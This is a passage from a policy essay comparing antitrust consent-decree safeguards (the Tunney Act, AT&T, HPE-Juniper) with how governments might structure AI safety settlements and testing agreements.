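Officials could apply the same theory to AI safeguards. Developers already discuss with each other which requests their models should refuse. The FTC could call this coordination against a viewpoint, and approve a developer's next merger only if the company promised not to refuse requests on ideological grounds unless a customer asked it to. Anthropic sued when the Pentagon tried to punish it for keeping its safeguards, but a developer that had consented to an FTC order like this would have given up its right to appeal. Supporters of safety terms should find this uncomfortable, since they also hope to get promises from companies that need an official's approval.

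### How the safeguards have performed

**Disclosure of contacts** has worked only when someone checked it. Congress passed the Tunney Act after the Nixon administration settled a merger case with the conglomerate ITT, which was accused of offering to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention. HPE's list of contacts under the Act left out a lobbyist's talks with Justice Department leaders and its own meetings with the CIA and the Pentagon. Pitts found that HPE should have disclosed them but imposed no penalty because the states had since uncovered the facts. A stronger rule would restart the 60-day comment period whenever a company omitted a contact. Contracts for frontier models could also require companies to disclose their contacts.

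**Publishing the terms** of a settlement leads to small fixes more often than to changes in the main deal. After public comments on the HPE settlement, the parties dropped a clause that limited how many Juniper employees the buyer of the license could hire. But the government had told the public that the only alternative to settling was a trial, when it had considered at least three others. AI testing agreements are harder to inspect than court settlements. Officials keep secret even the threshold at which a model falls under the government's 2026 testing scheme, so outsiders can't tell whether they apply it evenly.

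The strength of **review by a judge** depends on what happens if the judge rejects the settlement. In 1982 AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid the Tunney Act by calling their new settlement a modification of the 1956 decree. Judge Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous" at best, took more than 600 comments and demanded changes, including a power for the court to enforce the decree on its own initiative. If the parties refused, he would resume a nearly finished trial and leave the 1956 decree in force. AT&T badly wanted to escape that decree so it could sell computers, and the parties accepted. Judge Pitts had no comparable threat in the HPE-Juniper case, and after his ruling, legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act still had any force, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). Officials who want a judge to protect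 a safety settlement should therefore put their evidence on the record before they settle.

Independent monitors can't fix a bad order. The Omnicom monitor, for example, may do an excellent job of enforcing a term that the FTC should not have imposed. Microsoft's committee found defects because the decree gave its engineers something to test, whereas Facebook's first assessor approved a privacy program while the company already knew of a serious leak.

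**Expiry dates** limit the damage from a mistake. The 1956 decree had no end date and kept AT&T out of the computer business for a quarter of a century. When Greene barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines, he set the ban to end after seven years if AT&T asked, unless competitive conditions clearly required more time. He lifted it in 1989. A presumption that the restriction will end suits limits on a company's business or on what its models may output. It would work poorly for safety testing, because a developer could wait for the duty to lapse. The developer should instead have to show that the tests are no longer needed.

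Open standards ended the dispute over telephone connections. By 1979 the FCC had set up a program to register any manufacturer's equipment that met published technical standards, which made AT&T's protective device unnecessary. This worked because a public agency, rather than AT&T, judged the equipment. CAISI could do the same for AI by publishing its test methods and pass marks while keeping the individual test questions secret.

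**Rights for third parties** have worked best when they let outsiders do more than object. In 1968 a judge refused to let a private communications company join the Bell case to argue that a Bell subsidiary was breaking the decree. The states in the HPE case could question witnesses and exposed the lobbying, but they could not change the result. The states in the Live Nation case were plaintiffs, so they could reject the federal settlement and win without the Justice Department. A safety settlement should have several states as plaintiffs from the start, each with its own power to enforce the terms. Contracts offer no close equivalent, because a losing bidder can challenge an award but a member of the public usually cannot enforce a testing clause that the agency chooses to ignore.
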